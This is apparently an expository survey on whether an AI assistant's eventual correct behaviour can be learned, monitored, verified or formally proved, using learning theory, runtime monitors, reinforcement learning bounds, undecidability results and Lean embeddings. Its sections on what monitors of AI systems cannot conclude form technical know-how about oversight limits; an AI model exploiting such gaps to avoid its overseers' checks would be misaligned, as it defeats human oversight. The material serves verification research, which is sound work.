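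The theorems allow the learner to be any function from observations to beliefs, including one that no program can compute. Gierasimczuk calls such results purely "structural". An impossibility result therefore applies to every program, but a possibility result does not guarantee that any program can do the learning. She adds that results about computable learners challenge a common picture of rational inquiry, in which a learner always accounts for all the data so far and changes its guess only when the data contradict it.

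### Preferences that no assistant can learn

No assistant can learn how many wet mugs a person accepts if "any number" is one of the possibilities. Suppose one could. Then for a person with no limit there would be a locking sequence, a finite sequence of accepted numbers after which the assistant believes "no limit" whatever else this person accepts. That sequence has a largest number, say 12, so a person whose limit is 12 could have produced it too. A person with no limit would also accept everything the person whose limit is 12 accepts afterwards, so the assistant would keep believing "no limit" and never learn their actual limit.

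This is one of the paper's examples of a non-learnable space, and Gierasimczuk gives the corresponding example with sets of numbers. Any two kinds of person differ observably, since there is always a load that one accepts and the other doesn't, but learning requires more than that. For each kind, there must also be some finite body of evidence after which every remaining rival, if it were the true one, would eventually do something impossible for that kind. A person with a limit of 12 never does anything that would be impossible for someone with no limit.

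Small changes to the example make it learnable. If everyone has some limit, the assistant can guess the largest number accepted so far. Adding people with no limit is enough to make the example unlearnable from acceptances alone. If the assistant sees refusals instead, it can guess "no limit" until the first refusal and then guess the largest number that the refusals still allow. Refusals can therefore teach the assistant something that acceptances cannot, which is a reason to want people to correct an AI system as well as approve of what it does.

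The assistant can learn from refusals only if they happen, and nobody can refuse a load of 13 wet mugs that it never delivers. The framework, however, assumes that observations arrive whatever the learner does. For a learner that also acts, a possibility result holds only if its actions produce the evidence.

Another non-learnable space in the paper has four states and two observable properties. We can illustrate it with people who can see only the two lower shelves without a stool, and so object only to the use of shelf 1 or shelf 2. Someone who wants shelf 1 objects to shelf 2, and someone who wants shelf 2 objects to shelf 1. Someone who wants shelf 3 or shelf 4 objects to both lower shelves, so no learner can tell these two wants apart, however long it waits. But a learner can solve the question "upper or lower?" by believing "lower" until it has seen objections to both lower shelves.

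### What a learner has to believe along the way

A simple way to revise beliefs is to rank the possibilities by plausibility, discard those that the observations exclude, and believe whatever is true in the most plausible ones left. Logicians call this AGM conditioning, after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. The main theorem of *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems* is that this method is universal, meaning that for every solvable question some ranking makes it work, though that ranking may have to be strange.

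To learn the answer to a question, an assistant may need prior beliefs about matters that nobody asked about. Suppose a person drinks either tea or coffee, with or without milk. The assistant can observe which drink they have and whether they add milk, but it never gets proof that they don't take milk. People who take tea without milk or coffee with milk want shelf 3, and the others want shelf 4. If the assistant ranks only the two shelves by plausibility and favours shelf 3, it is permanently wrong about someone who drinks black coffee, because it can never rule out coffee with milk. If it favours shelf 4, it is permanently wrong about someone who drinks tea without milk. If it ranks the shelves equally, it never forms an opinion about either person. It can avoid these failures by assuming that people don't take milk until it sees them add some, so it needs a belief about milk to answer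 a question about shelves.

The ranking may also have no most plausible possibility. Suppose that everyone has some limit on wet mugs and the assistant sees only refusals. If a person's limit is 12, all their refusals are also compatible with a limit of 11, so to learn the limit the assistant has to find 12 more plausible than 11. For the same reason, it has to find 13 more plausible than 12, and so on. Before the first refusal, it therefore believes that the limit is above 5, above 6, and above every other number, although no limit could make all these beliefs true. The paper describes such occasional inconsistency as unavoidable for a universal method.

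### Exact weights and noisy people

Some preferences are a matter of degree. Let w be the weight between 0 and 1 that a person gives to speed over neatness when the assistant tidies up. Suppose each observation confines w to an interval between two fractions, and the intervals become as narrow as we like. Even then, no learner can identify w exactly for every possible person. A learner can settle on a value only if it believes that value after some finite sequence of observations, and there are only countably many such sequences but uncountably many values.

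Many coarser questions about w are solvable. When asked whether w is above ½, the learner answers "no" until an interval lies wholly above ½. The learner can also find which tenth, hundredth or thousandth of the range w falls in, if each boundary is assigned to the division above it. Each answer is then locally closed, because it includes its lower boundary but not its upper one.

A question can have few answers and still be unsolvable. "Is w a fraction?" has only two. A learner can verify "yes" in the limit by going through a list of all fractions and checking whether the first one not yet excluded stays the same. It cannot verify "no", because by a classical theorem of topology the irrational numbers are not a countable union of locally closed sets. This question is unlikely to matter for any practical decision, but it shows that solvability depends on the topological structure of the answers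 as well as their number.

The theorems so far assume that every observation is true, but people also make mistakes. If a person sometimes objects to the correct shelf by accident, an objection no longer rules anything out. In *Learning Probabilities*, Baltag, Rafiee Rad and Smets (2019) study a learner who repeatedly samples from an unknown probability distribution, for example by tossing a coin of unknown bias. A learner who only discarded possibilities that the observations ruled out would never change its mind, because any finite series of heads and tails is compatible with almost any bias.

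Their learner instead multiplies each candidate's plausibility by the probability that the candidate gives to the observations, then believes the most plausible candidate. In one example, the learner begins by believing that a coin is fair. After three heads in a row, a bias of 0.8 towards heads has become more plausible than 0.75 or 0.9. They prove that, for any margin of error, the learner's belief eventually stays within that margin of the true distribution with probability 1. If there are finitely many candidates, it settles on the right one with probability 1. Both results require the true distribution to be among the candidates and to start with plausibility above zero.

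"With probability 1" is weaker than "on every run". Suppose a person objects to a wrong shelf with probability one half each day, independently of other days. The run on which they never object has probability zero but is still a run of the model, so ◇□fit fails for the assistant that moves only after an objection. A designer who accepts this model of people has to replace the claim about all runs with one about probability. The theorem also requires a fixed distribution, so it doesn't cover someone whose habits change.

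### What behaviour leaves undetermined

Even if we could watch a person for ever and learn exactly how they behave in every situation, we still might not know what they want. *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) explains behaviour using a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. Someone who always puts the mugs on shelf 3 may want them there and plan well, may hate shelf 3 and reliably do the opposite of what would please them, or may have no preference and act from habit. Any reward function fits the behaviour if paired with a suitable planner. In learning-theoretic terms, these pairs are states that satisfy the same observable properties, like wanting shelf 3 and wanting shelf 4 when nobody has a stool.

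Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some of the absurd combinations are about as simple as the simplest one that fits the behaviour. The learner needs an assumption that behaviour alone cannot supply, such as one about when people make mistakes. Asking people what they want doesn't avoid this, because an answer is also behaviour, and believing it is an assumption.

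Some ambiguity remains even if we know how people plan. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which reward functions various kinds of data cannot distinguish. If people always choose the best action, their choices show which action is best but not by how much. If they choose better actions more often, in a way the learner knows exactly, the frequencies also reveal the size of the differences, but at least two kinds of ambiguity remain.

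One is called potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where γ < 1 is the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. If Φ is bounded, the discounted added terms sum to −Φ(s₀) over a whole run, where s₀ is the starting state. This sum doesn't depend on what the assistant does, so it cannot affect which behaviour is best. An assistant that learned the shaped reward would therefore act just as well as one that learned the original.

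The other ambiguity is more dangerous because it may go unnoticed until circumstances change. Suppose that whenever a person puts a mug on shelf 3, it has an even chance of landing safely or getting chipped. One reward function gives 2 for a safe mug there and 0 for a chipped one, and another does the reverse. Shelf 3 is worth 1 on average under both. If shelf 1 is always worth ½, the person chooses shelf 3 either way, so you can't tell from their choices which function is theirs. The ambiguity starts to matter if a robot with steady hands takes over and mugs always land safely. Shelf 3 is then worth 2 under the first function and remains the best choice, but it is worth 0 under the second, so the robot should use shelf 1 instead.

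An assistant therefore needs an action that is good enough under every possibility the evidence leaves open, even if it doesn't know exactly what the person wants. For example, the unlearnable limit on wet mugs doesn't matter to an assistant that dries every mug, since everyone accepts a dry load. The limit does matter if drying takes so long that the person would rather have some wet mugs. The assistant whose owner has no stool cannot find out whether to use shelf 3 or shelf 4, and no single shelf suits both possible owners. Nothing it does with the mugs can satisfy ◇□fit for both, so the only remedy is another source of evidence, such as a truthful answer from the person.

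### What assistance games assume

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the human's help part of the problem. It describes a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ representing what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, but the robot starts with a probability distribution over θ's possible values and observes what the human does. Such games are now usually called assistance games.

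Since both players want the same outcome, teaching can be worthwhile for the human. A person who puts away one mug while the assistant watches might choose the shelf that best shows their overall wishes, even if it isn't the best place for that mug. The paper shows that such teaching can do better than acting as an expert would alone.

The set-up avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by assuming that the robot knows how the human's behaviour depends on θ, so it interprets the human's actions correctly. The robot must also give the true θ positive probability, and the true θ must stay the same. If the robot's model of the human is wrong, more observations may make the robot more confident in a wrong value. If two values of θ lead to the same human behaviour, the robot cannot tell them apart by watching.

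Even when all these assumptions hold, playing the game optimally does not guarantee eventual learning. Suppose a day with the mugs on the right shelf is worth 1, a day with them on a wrong shelf is worth 0, and each day of delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth. Having the right shelf from today on is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Asking the person immediately reveals the right shelf, but it annoys them, which reduces the total value by 1. If the assistant thinks it is wrong with probability p, asking gains 10p on average, so it is worthwhile only if p is above one tenth. An assistant that is 95 per cent sure never asks. If no other evidence arrives, it stays wrong for ever in one case out of twenty, and on those runs ◇□fit is false. The assistant acts optimally for the shared reward, but that reward puts little value on the distant future, so anyone who wants ◇□fit on every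 run has to require it separately.

### Logics with a learner in them

The results so far are theorems about learners, stated in ordinary mathematical language. *Bridging learning theory and dynamic epistemic logic* (2009) aimed to provide the basis for a modal logic for stating them. It starts from dynamic epistemic logic, which describes how an agent's knowledge changes when the agent receives information. *A dynamic logic for learning theory* (2018) presents a full system of this kind with a complete set of axioms.

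Its formulas have an operator [o], where [o]p means that p holds after the learner observes o, provided that o is true. Another operator, L, stands for the learner's conjecture after a sequence of observations. The learner believes p, written Bp, when its conjecture implies p. The knowledge operator K works as before, with states in place of runs.

The system extends an older logic that also has an operator for "after any further true observation". We can write this operator as [any], and write ⟨some⟩ for "after some further true observation", where one observation may combine finitely many pieces of data. The two standards of learning then become

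p → ⟨some⟩Kp

for conclusive learning, and

p → ⟨some⟩[any]Bp

for learning in the limit. The second formula says that if p is true, there is some evidence after which no further true evidence would make the learner stop believing it. This is the idea of a locking sequence in symbols. If the learner's beliefs depend only on what it has observed and not on the order, the formula guarantees that the learner comes to believe p for good on every complete history of evidence.

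The formula with ⟨some⟩ and [any] resembles ◇□Bp, but its operators range over all the ways the evidence might continue, while the temporal operators range over later times on a single run. A learner can satisfy ◇□Bp on a particular run because the evidence happened to arrive in a convenient order. The formula with ⟨some⟩ and [any] leaves out how long the evidence takes to arrive, so a designer who cares about timing still needs temporal operators.

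Both new formulas describe one given learner. To say that p is learnable at all, we must say that some learner satisfies the formula. In *The Logic of AGM Learning from Partial Observations*, Baltag, Özgün and Vargas-Sandoval (2020) give a complete set of axioms for learners that revise their beliefs by the AGM rules. They note that if we allow any such learner, learnability with certainty corresponds to finite identification, and inductive learnability corresponds to identification in the limit.

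Baltag, Li and Pedersen (2019), in *On the Right Path*, add a teacher. Their learner moves through a network of ideas from a starting point to a goal, following links that represent inferences it believes are correct, though some are wrong. After each move, the teacher may reveal a correct link that the learner has missed or remove a wrong one. If the learner has already used the wrong link, it returns to the point just before that link. Both players win together, and only if the learner reaches the goal entirely by correct links. In one example, the learner reaches the goal by a wrong inference, and the teacher sends it back to find a sound route.

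The rule excludes a learner that is right by luck, like the assistant that uses shelf 3 out of habit. For games on a finite network, a formula of the logic can express that the two players have a winning strategy. But the game relies on a teacher who can tell correct inferences from incorrect ones, which a person overseeing an AI system cannot always do.

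## Can anyone tell from finite observation whether the claim holds?

An overseer wants to know whether ◇□fit is true of a particular assistant. In the best case, the overseer sees every day whether the mugs are on the right shelf.

### What a monitor can conclude

Runtime verification uses a program called a monitor to check a single run as it happens. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, give the monitor three possible verdicts. After each observation, the verdict is "true" if every infinite continuation of the history so far satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. They also give a procedure that turns an LTL formula into the smallest deterministic monitor with these verdicts. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, proves that no later observation can change a "true" or "false" verdict.

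| Formula | "True" comes | "False" comes |
|---|---|---|
| □¬harm | never | on the first day with harm |
| ◇fit | on the first fit day | never |
| ¬harm U fit | on the first fit day, if nothing broke earlier | on the first day with harm, if there has been no fit |
| □◇fit | never | never |
| ◇□fit | never | never |

The last row holds because any history could be followed by only fit days or only wrong days. After a thousand years of correctly placed mugs, the monitor is no closer to a verdict than it was on day 0.

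A monitor that has no verdict yet may still reach one. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) gives the example of p U q after several days on which only p has held. If q holds the next day, the formula is true, and if neither holds, it is false. The literature calls a history "ugly" if no finite extension of it can produce a verdict. For ◇□fit, every history is ugly, including the empty one.

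On the usual definition, which *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) follows, a single ugly history makes a formula non-monitorable. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) compares this with a weaker standard, which requires only that at least one history not be ugly. Its example is p ∧ □◇p. If p fails on day 0, the monitor can return "false" at once, but if p holds on day 0, it will never return a verdict. Running such a monitor for one day might be useful. ◇□fit doesn't meet even the weaker standard.

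The overseer can reach more verdicts by knowing something about the system. *Runtime Verification* defines verdicts relative to a system and to what a given observer can see of it, so only continuations the system could produce count. An overseer who knows how the assistant and the person behave can answer "true" to ◇□fit on the first fit day, because the assistant that rules out shelves never leaves the right one. An overseer who sees only the corrections has to wait for the third. Both verdicts depend on an accurate description of the assistant, and an overnight software update could make that description false.

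### Verdicts that may change

We could also let the monitor revise its verdicts. Some monitors replace "inconclusive" with "presumably true" or "presumably false", depending on whether the formula would be true if the run ended today. For ◇□fit, the verdict depends on whether the mugs are on the right shelf today. If ◇□fit is true, the verdict eventually stays at "presumably true". If it is false, the verdict keeps returning to "presumably false", but it may keep switching to "presumably true" in between.

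In learning theory terms, this monitor verifies ◇□fit in the limit. Deciding it in the limit would require a monitor to settle on the correct answer whether the formula is true or false. No monitor can do this, for much the same reason that ◇□fit is not a recurrence property. An adversary can show the monitor fit days until it outputs "yes", then wrong days until it outputs "no", and so on. The monitor then either settles on a wrong answer or never settles.

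*Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (Namachivayam, 2026) shows how an overseer can work around part of this problem. In its example, Alice agrees to keep enough assets in an account as collateral for Bob, who can check the account at every step. Bob cannot decide in the limit whether the account "eventually always" holds enough. But for any fixed k, he can decide whether it dips below the required amount at most k times and eventually always holds enough.

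Let k be 2, and suppose the account starts with enough in it. Bob says "yes" while the account holds enough and has dipped at most twice, and "no" otherwise. In the worst case, he switches to "no" at each of the first two dips and back to "yes" at each recovery, then switches to "no" permanently at the third dip. That makes five changes of mind, or 2k + 1 in general, so Bob can use this method if he is willing to change his mind five times. Suppose the account dips once and then recovers permanently. Bob changes his mind twice and ends at "yes". The claim he now believes implies that the account eventually always holds enough, so he has a stable, true and justified belief in something he couldn't have decided in the limit.

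Namachivayam proves that an observer can decide a claim with at most n changes of answer after the first "yes" exactly when the claim is a nested difference of n + 1 open sets, each containing the next. For Bob, the six sets are the runs that start with enough collateral, then those with a first dip, a first recovery, a second dip, a second recovery, and a third dip. We take the first set, remove the second, put back the third, and so on, which leaves the runs on which Bob should end at "yes".

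The method can end on the wrong answer. If the account dips three times and then holds enough forever, "eventually always" is true but Bob ends at "no". A larger k would have covered this run, but no k covers every run on which the claim is true. Bob also never finds out that the last dip has already happened. For an overseer of the mugs, "at most two lapses, then always right" is therefore a more useful claim than ◇□fit, if there is some reason to expect so few lapses.

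### Learning the behaviour from practice

During training, the assistant can practise over many runs, and an overseer may hope that enough practice will produce behaviour that satisfies the formula with high probability. Theorems about reinforcement learning usually model the environment as a Markov decision process with finitely many states. In each state the agent chooses an action, and the state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. The agent doesn't know these probabilities. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

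Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, ask when an algorithm can guarantee a good policy after finitely many samples. They use the standard of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. For every Markov decision process, every ε > 0 and every δ between 0 and 1, the algorithm must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of states and the number of actions.

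An LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that there is a fixed number H such that the first H steps of any run settle whether the formula holds. The finitary properties are exactly those that are both safety and guarantee properties, so they include "right by day 7" but not □¬harm, ◇fit, □◇fit or ◇□fit. This theorem also covers algorithms that can sample any action in any state on demand, which is not normally possible in practice.

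The proof uses two very small decision processes, which we can picture as households where the assistant may ask about the shelves either by note or in person. On most days the person ignores the question, but with probability p they react, and the reaction is final. In one household, the person responds to a note by explaining where everything goes, and to a question in person by banning the assistant from the kitchen. In the other household, these reactions are swapped. The goal is for the person to eventually explain, and an assistant that always uses the right method achieves it with probability 1.

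Until the person reacts, the two households look the same. Any policy's chances of success in the two add up to 1, so no policy can do well in both. The probability of seeing no reaction in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, and an algorithm that has seen none fails in at least one of the households at least half the time. To keep the chance of failure down to δ, it therefore needs (1 − p)ᴺ/2 ≤ δ, which gives

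N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For a 5 per cent chance of failure, this is 22 samples if p is 0.1, 2,302 if p is 0.001, and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. The number of states and actions is the same in all three cases, so no polynomial in the permitted quantities can bound N.

To extend the argument to every formula that isn't finitary, Yang and colleagues look for a run that repeats a loop forever, where after any number of repetitions some detour would change whether the formula holds. For ◇□fit, the loop is another day on the wrong shelf and the detour is being right from then on. Replacing the days without a reaction in the small example with the loop gives a counterexample for the new formula.

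They also tested existing algorithms on the pair of processes, with p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. For each value of p, the chance of learning a good policy rose towards 1 with enough samples, but the number needed for a 90 per cent chance rose steeply as p fell, so a developer who doesn't know p can't tell how many samples are enough.

Safety properties are no easier to learn in this sense. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety specifications. Their decision process offers a choice between staying in one safe-looking state and moving permanently to another. For example, an heirloom stands on a table, and each day an assistant can leave it there or put it in a cabinet that then locks for good. One of the two places is steady.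 In the other, the heirloom falls with some small probability d each day, so it will almost certainly break eventually. A policy that is nearly optimal when the table is steady must almost certainly leave the heirloom there for ever, and that policy almost certainly fails when the table is the unsteady place.

In the version of PAC learning that Alur and colleagues use, the algorithm outputs a new policy after each sample, and with probability at least 0.9, say, no more than N of these policies may be bad, where N must not depend on d. Each of the first 2N + 1 policies is bad in at least one of the two cases, so more than N of them are bad in one case or the other. If d is small enough, the probability that nothing falls during the first 2N + 1 samples is at least 0.9. When N is 500, one in ten thousand is small enough. As long as nothing falls, the algorithm has the same evidence in both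 cases. If the guarantee held, it would be met with probability at least 0.9 in each case, so it would be met without a fall in those samples with probability at least 0.8. But the same series of policies cannot meet it in both cases, and two incompatible events cannot each have probability 0.8, so no algorithm can give this guarantee.

A monitor can refute □¬harm ("harm never occurs") as soon as harm occurs, but no fixed amount of accident-free training guarantees that the learned policy will keep the formula true. A table from which nothing ever falls and a table from which something falls once in a million days are almost the same environment, but over an unending run the probability of □¬harm is 1 with the first and 0 with the second. Discounted rewards, which give more weight to the near future, differ only slightly between the two tables, so they are easier to learn from but a poor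 substitute for the formula.

Knowing more about the environment restores a guarantee. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) lets the number of samples also depend on a quantity called the ε-recurrence time. Under a fixed policy, a run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and in which it keeps returning to every state. The ε-recurrence time is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run has visited every state of such a set twice. For a decision process, it is the largest such value over all policies that depend only on the current state.

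Their algorithm keeps an estimate of the environment and assumes that any action it hasn't tried often enough leads to success, so the agent tries those actions. It stops once every action that its current policy could use within the recurrence time has been tried often enough. The resulting policy is close to optimal with high probability.

The catch is that someone has to know the recurrence time or a bound on it. Perez and colleagues show that the number of states |S| and the smallest non-zero transition probability p are enough, since the recurrence time is at most

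2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p^|S|).

With three states, p = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 22,000 steps. With ten states, it is more than 700 billion. The true recurrence time may be far shorter, but a developer who knows only |S| and p can't rely on that. If the system includes a person, few people could even supply p, because they would need to know the probability of that person's least likely action.

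### What average rewards achieve

Even without finite-sample guarantees, a learning algorithm can produce policies that eventually become optimal. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* that such an algorithm exists for every LTL objective and for the somewhat larger class of ω-regular objectives, those that a finite automaton reading infinite runs can recognize.

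The first step is to translate the formula into rewards so that maximizing the long-run average reward also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. Rewards that depend only on the current move can't always do this. Suppose a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that visits once and never returns has the same long-run average reward as one that never goes, because a single visit doesn't change the average. The rewards must therefore also depend on earlier moves, which a finite automaton called a reward machine can track.

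The machine tracks the state of the formula's automaton and records every move. From this record it computes routines that would satisfy the formula if the agent followed them forever. A routine is a closed set of states with one prescribed action in each. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent follows the chosen routine. If the agent deviates, the reward stops until a move occurs that the machine has not recorded. A policy's average reward never exceeds its probability of satisfying the formula, and some policy's average reward equals the highest possible probability. Near-optimal policies for the reward are therefore near-optimal for the formula.

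The remaining step is to learn the average-reward policy, which Le and colleagues do by solving a series of discounted problems. In round k, the discount factor is 1 − 1/k, the permitted error is 1/k and the permitted probability of failure is 1/k². The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. From some round on, every policy the algorithm learns is optimal, so the training process learns in the limit, as the assistant does. Nobody can say in advance which round that will be, and the algorithm does not indicate when it has reached it.

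The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and an agent that observes the state fully. It also assumes that the reward machine can determine from each move whether "fit" is true. These assumptions fail if the person's preferences are a hidden part of the state, but the reason for wanting an assistant that learns was to learn such preferences.

That algorithm trains its agent in a simulator. Kazemi and colleagues consider an agent with a single lifetime and no resets. They prove convergence for absolute liveness properties, such as ◇□fit, in a communicating decision process, where every state is reachable from every other under some policy. The best achievable probability of satisfying such a property is then either 0 or 1. Combining the environment with an automaton for the formula can break this mutual reachability, because the automaton may enter a state it cannot leave, so they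 design the reward machine to preserve it. They also extend the result to weakly communicating processes, in which some states may not be mutually reachable.

The communicating assumption matters here because it rules out the person who bans the assistant for good and the cabinet that locks, the two examples that made learning impossible within a fixed number of samples. An agent that can undo any mistake can safely make mistakes while learning, but if some are irreversible, an agent with a single lifetime may lose the chance to satisfy the formula before it has learned how.

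### Deciding from the program

No general method can settle the question for arbitrary programs from their code alone, so an overseer with access to the assistant's code may still have to wait for evidence. Logicians can, however, measure how far each formula is from being decidable. Take a program that receives no input, so that it has exactly one run, and let p be a condition that a computer can check at each step. The arithmetical hierarchy classifies questions by the quantifiers over whole numbers needed to state them. Σ classes start with "there is" and Π classes with "for every", and the subscript counts the alternating blocks of quantifiers.

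| Formula | Written with quantifiers | Class |
|---|---|---|
| □p | for every i, p holds at step i | Π₁ |
| ◇p | there is an i such that p holds at step i | Σ₁ |
| □◇p | for every i there is a j ≥ i such that p holds at step j | Π₂ |
| ◇□p | there is an i such that for every j ≥ i, p holds at step j | Σ₂ |

Each question is as hard as any in its class. If p means "the computation has finished", deciding ◇p is the halting problem. For □◇p, let program P run another program Q on all possible inputs in parallel, giving each a little more time in every round, and let p hold whenever one more of these runs finishes. Then □◇p is true exactly when Q halts on infinitely many inputs, a standard example of a hardest question in Π₂. The formula ◇□¬p is the negation of □◇p, so it is equally hard. A device that could solve the halting problem would settle the first two rows of the table but not the last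 two.

A real assistant also receives input. Suppose that each day the person gives one of finitely many replies, and the formula must hold for every infinite sequence of replies. □p, ◇p and □◇p stay in the same classes. For example, ◇p does because if every sequence of replies leads to p, there is a day by which all of them have reached it. But ◇□p leaves the arithmetical hierarchy, because in general no combination of quantifiers over whole numbers can replace the quantifier over infinite sequences of replies.

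*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) shows that no program can determine, for every AI system, whether all its outputs are acceptable. The paper assumes a judge, a program that determines whether a given output is acceptable for a given input. Suppose there were also a verifier that could read the code of any AI system and determine whether the judge would accept all its outputs. Someone could then build a system that runs the verifier on its own code, produces an unacceptable output if the verdict is "aligned", and produces only acceptable outputs if the verdict is "misaligned". The verifier is wrong about this system either way, so the verifier cannot exist. The formal version applies Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute.

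Melo and colleagues do not conclude that guaranteed alignment is impossible, because the theorem concerns a single method that works for every program, and developers can choose which programs to build. They can start from components with proven properties and combine them only by operations that preserve those properties, which yields an infinite supply of systems with guarantees. A simple case is a filter that runs the judge on each output and replaces any rejected output with a harmless one that the judge accepts. The filtered system satisfies the judge by construction, though it may not be very useful, and writing the judge is still the hard part.

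The filter works only if the system produces an output to check. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes, but an agent that calls the network in a loop may run forever. Melo and colleagues therefore propose requiring AI systems to reach a final state within a limited number of steps, for example by using a counter. If a finished run is treated as repeating its last state forever, ◇□fit is true exactly when "fit" holds in that state. This requirement suits a system with a single task better than an assistant that puts mugs away every day.

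They also claim that a guarantee of halting makes alignment decidable. This is true if inputs have a fixed length, as in their example of a network with L input bits, where one could in principle check all 2ᴸ inputs, but false if inputs can be arbitrarily long. For example, a program could take a number n, run some other program for n steps, and give an unacceptable output only if the other program has finished. It always halts, but to decide whether all its outputs are acceptable, one must decide whether the other program ever halts.

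For systems with finitely many states, model checking gives a definite answer. A model checker is a program that examines every run of a model by searching a graph of its states. If ◇□fit fails on some run, the mugs are wrong on infinitely many days of that run. Since there are only finitely many states, the run must return to one of the wrong ones, which forms a loop. Conversely, a run that repeats such a loop forever violates the formula. The model checker therefore only has to search for a loop that the system can reach and that contains a wrong day.

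Suppose the assistant tries shelves 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order, moving on after each correction. A state consists of the shelf the person wants and the shelf in use. Since the assistant never goes past the right shelf, there are ten reachable states, and in six of them the shelf is wrong. If the person says nothing, the state stays the same, so each of these six states loops back to itself. A model checker would report one of these loops as a counterexample, which describes the silent run. Now suppose the person always objects within seven days. Each of the six wrong states becomes seven, one for each day on that shelf, so there are 46 states including the four right ones. None of the 42 wrong states lies on a loop any more, so ◇□fit holds on every run of the model.

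Probabilities don't change the answer if the overseer knows them. Perez and colleagues note that an optimal policy for a known, finite decision process can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the process combined with the formula's automaton. The impossibility results about learning come from not knowing the environment, and the undecidability results from allowing unlimited memory.

Real computers have limited memory, so in theory their behaviour is decidable too. But M bits of memory allow 2ᴹ states, and Melo and colleagues point out that checking one computer exhaustively would take a much bigger one. Overseers therefore check small models, and the result applies to the real household only if the model includes everything that can happen there. If the person goes away for a fortnight while the mugs are on shelf 1, the run leaves the model's 46 states, and the result no longer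 applies.

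## How is such a claim stated and proved in a proof assistant?

A model checker can examine the 46 states of one small household, but it can't show that ◇□fit holds for every number of shelves and every delay before the person objects. That takes a general argument, which a proof assistant can check. People use this kind of program to write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and a small core of the program, the kernel, checks every step. Isabelle, HOL Light, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are widely used examples. Their basic languages do not contain □ and ◇, so users have to define these operators first. Logicians call defining one logic inside another an embedding.

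### A formula as a function or as data

In a shallow embedding, a formula is a function that takes a run and returns a statement about it. In Lean, this needs only a few lines:

```
variable {S : Type}                      -- S is the type of states
abbrev Run (S : Type) := Nat → S
abbrev Claim (S : Type) := Run S → Prop

def after (r : Run S) (i : Nat) : Run S := fun n => r (i + n)

def today (p : S → Prop) : Claim S := fun r => p (r 0)
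def always (p : Claim S) : Claim S := fun r => ∀ i, p (after r i)
def eventually (p : Claim S) : Claim S := fun r => ∃ i, p (after r i)

def learns (fit : S → Prop) : Claim S := eventually (always (today fit))
```

The last line is ◇□fit. Unfolding its definitions gives ∃ i, ∀ j, fit (r (i + j)), an ordinary statement about whole numbers, so any tool the proof assistant has for such statements works on it.

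In a deep embedding, a formula is a piece of data, a tree of symbols, and a separate function evaluates it on a run:

```
inductive Formula (S : Type) where
  | today (p : S → Prop)
  | not (f : Formula S)
  | always (f : Formula S)
  | eventually (f : Formula S)

def holds : Formula S → Run S → Prop
  | .today p, r => p (r 0)
  | .not f, r => ¬ holds f r
  | .always f, r => ∀ i, holds f (after r i)
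  | .eventually f, r => ∃ i, holds f (after r i)

def learnsDeep (fit : S → Prop) : Formula S :=
  .eventually (.always (.today fit))
```

A deep embedding takes more work, but it lets users prove things about the logic itself. In a shallow embedding, □p and ¬◇¬p are the same function because they are true on the same runs, so no function could count the operators in them. A deep embedding represents them as two different trees, so a user can count their operators or prove by induction on the tree that every formula has some feature. Bozzelli and colleagues proved that no HyperCTL* formula matches a certain knowledge formula. Their theorem is about all HyperCTL* formulas, so a formal proof of it would need a deep embedding.

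One can combine the deep and shallow versions by proving that they agree, meaning that a deep formula holds on a run exactly when its shallow translation does. The proof is an induction with one case per operator. People can then prove a formula in the more convenient shallow version and transfer the result to the deep one. *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (2025) presents automatic proofs of this agreement for propositional modal logic, and *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL* (2026) does the same for a logic with quantifiers over individuals.

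The transfer is not always complete. *Monadic Second-Order Logic in HOL* (2026) treats a logic that can also quantify over sets. In the paper's lightest shallow version, a proof establishes the deep formula only for a restricted class of models, and the finite counterexamples that a search tool reports are only potential ones.

### From modal logic to temporal libraries

Simple type theory is Alonzo Church's formal language in which every expression has a type, such as "individual", "truth value" or "function from individuals to truth values". In *Quantified Multimodal Logics in Simple Type Theory* (2009), Benzmüller and Paulson embedded modal logic in this language by treating a modal statement as a function from possible worlds to truth values. For any relation R between worlds, □ᴿp is true at world w if p is true at every world v that R relates to w. They proved that the embedding is sound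 and complete, which means that a modal formula is valid exactly when its translation is a theorem.

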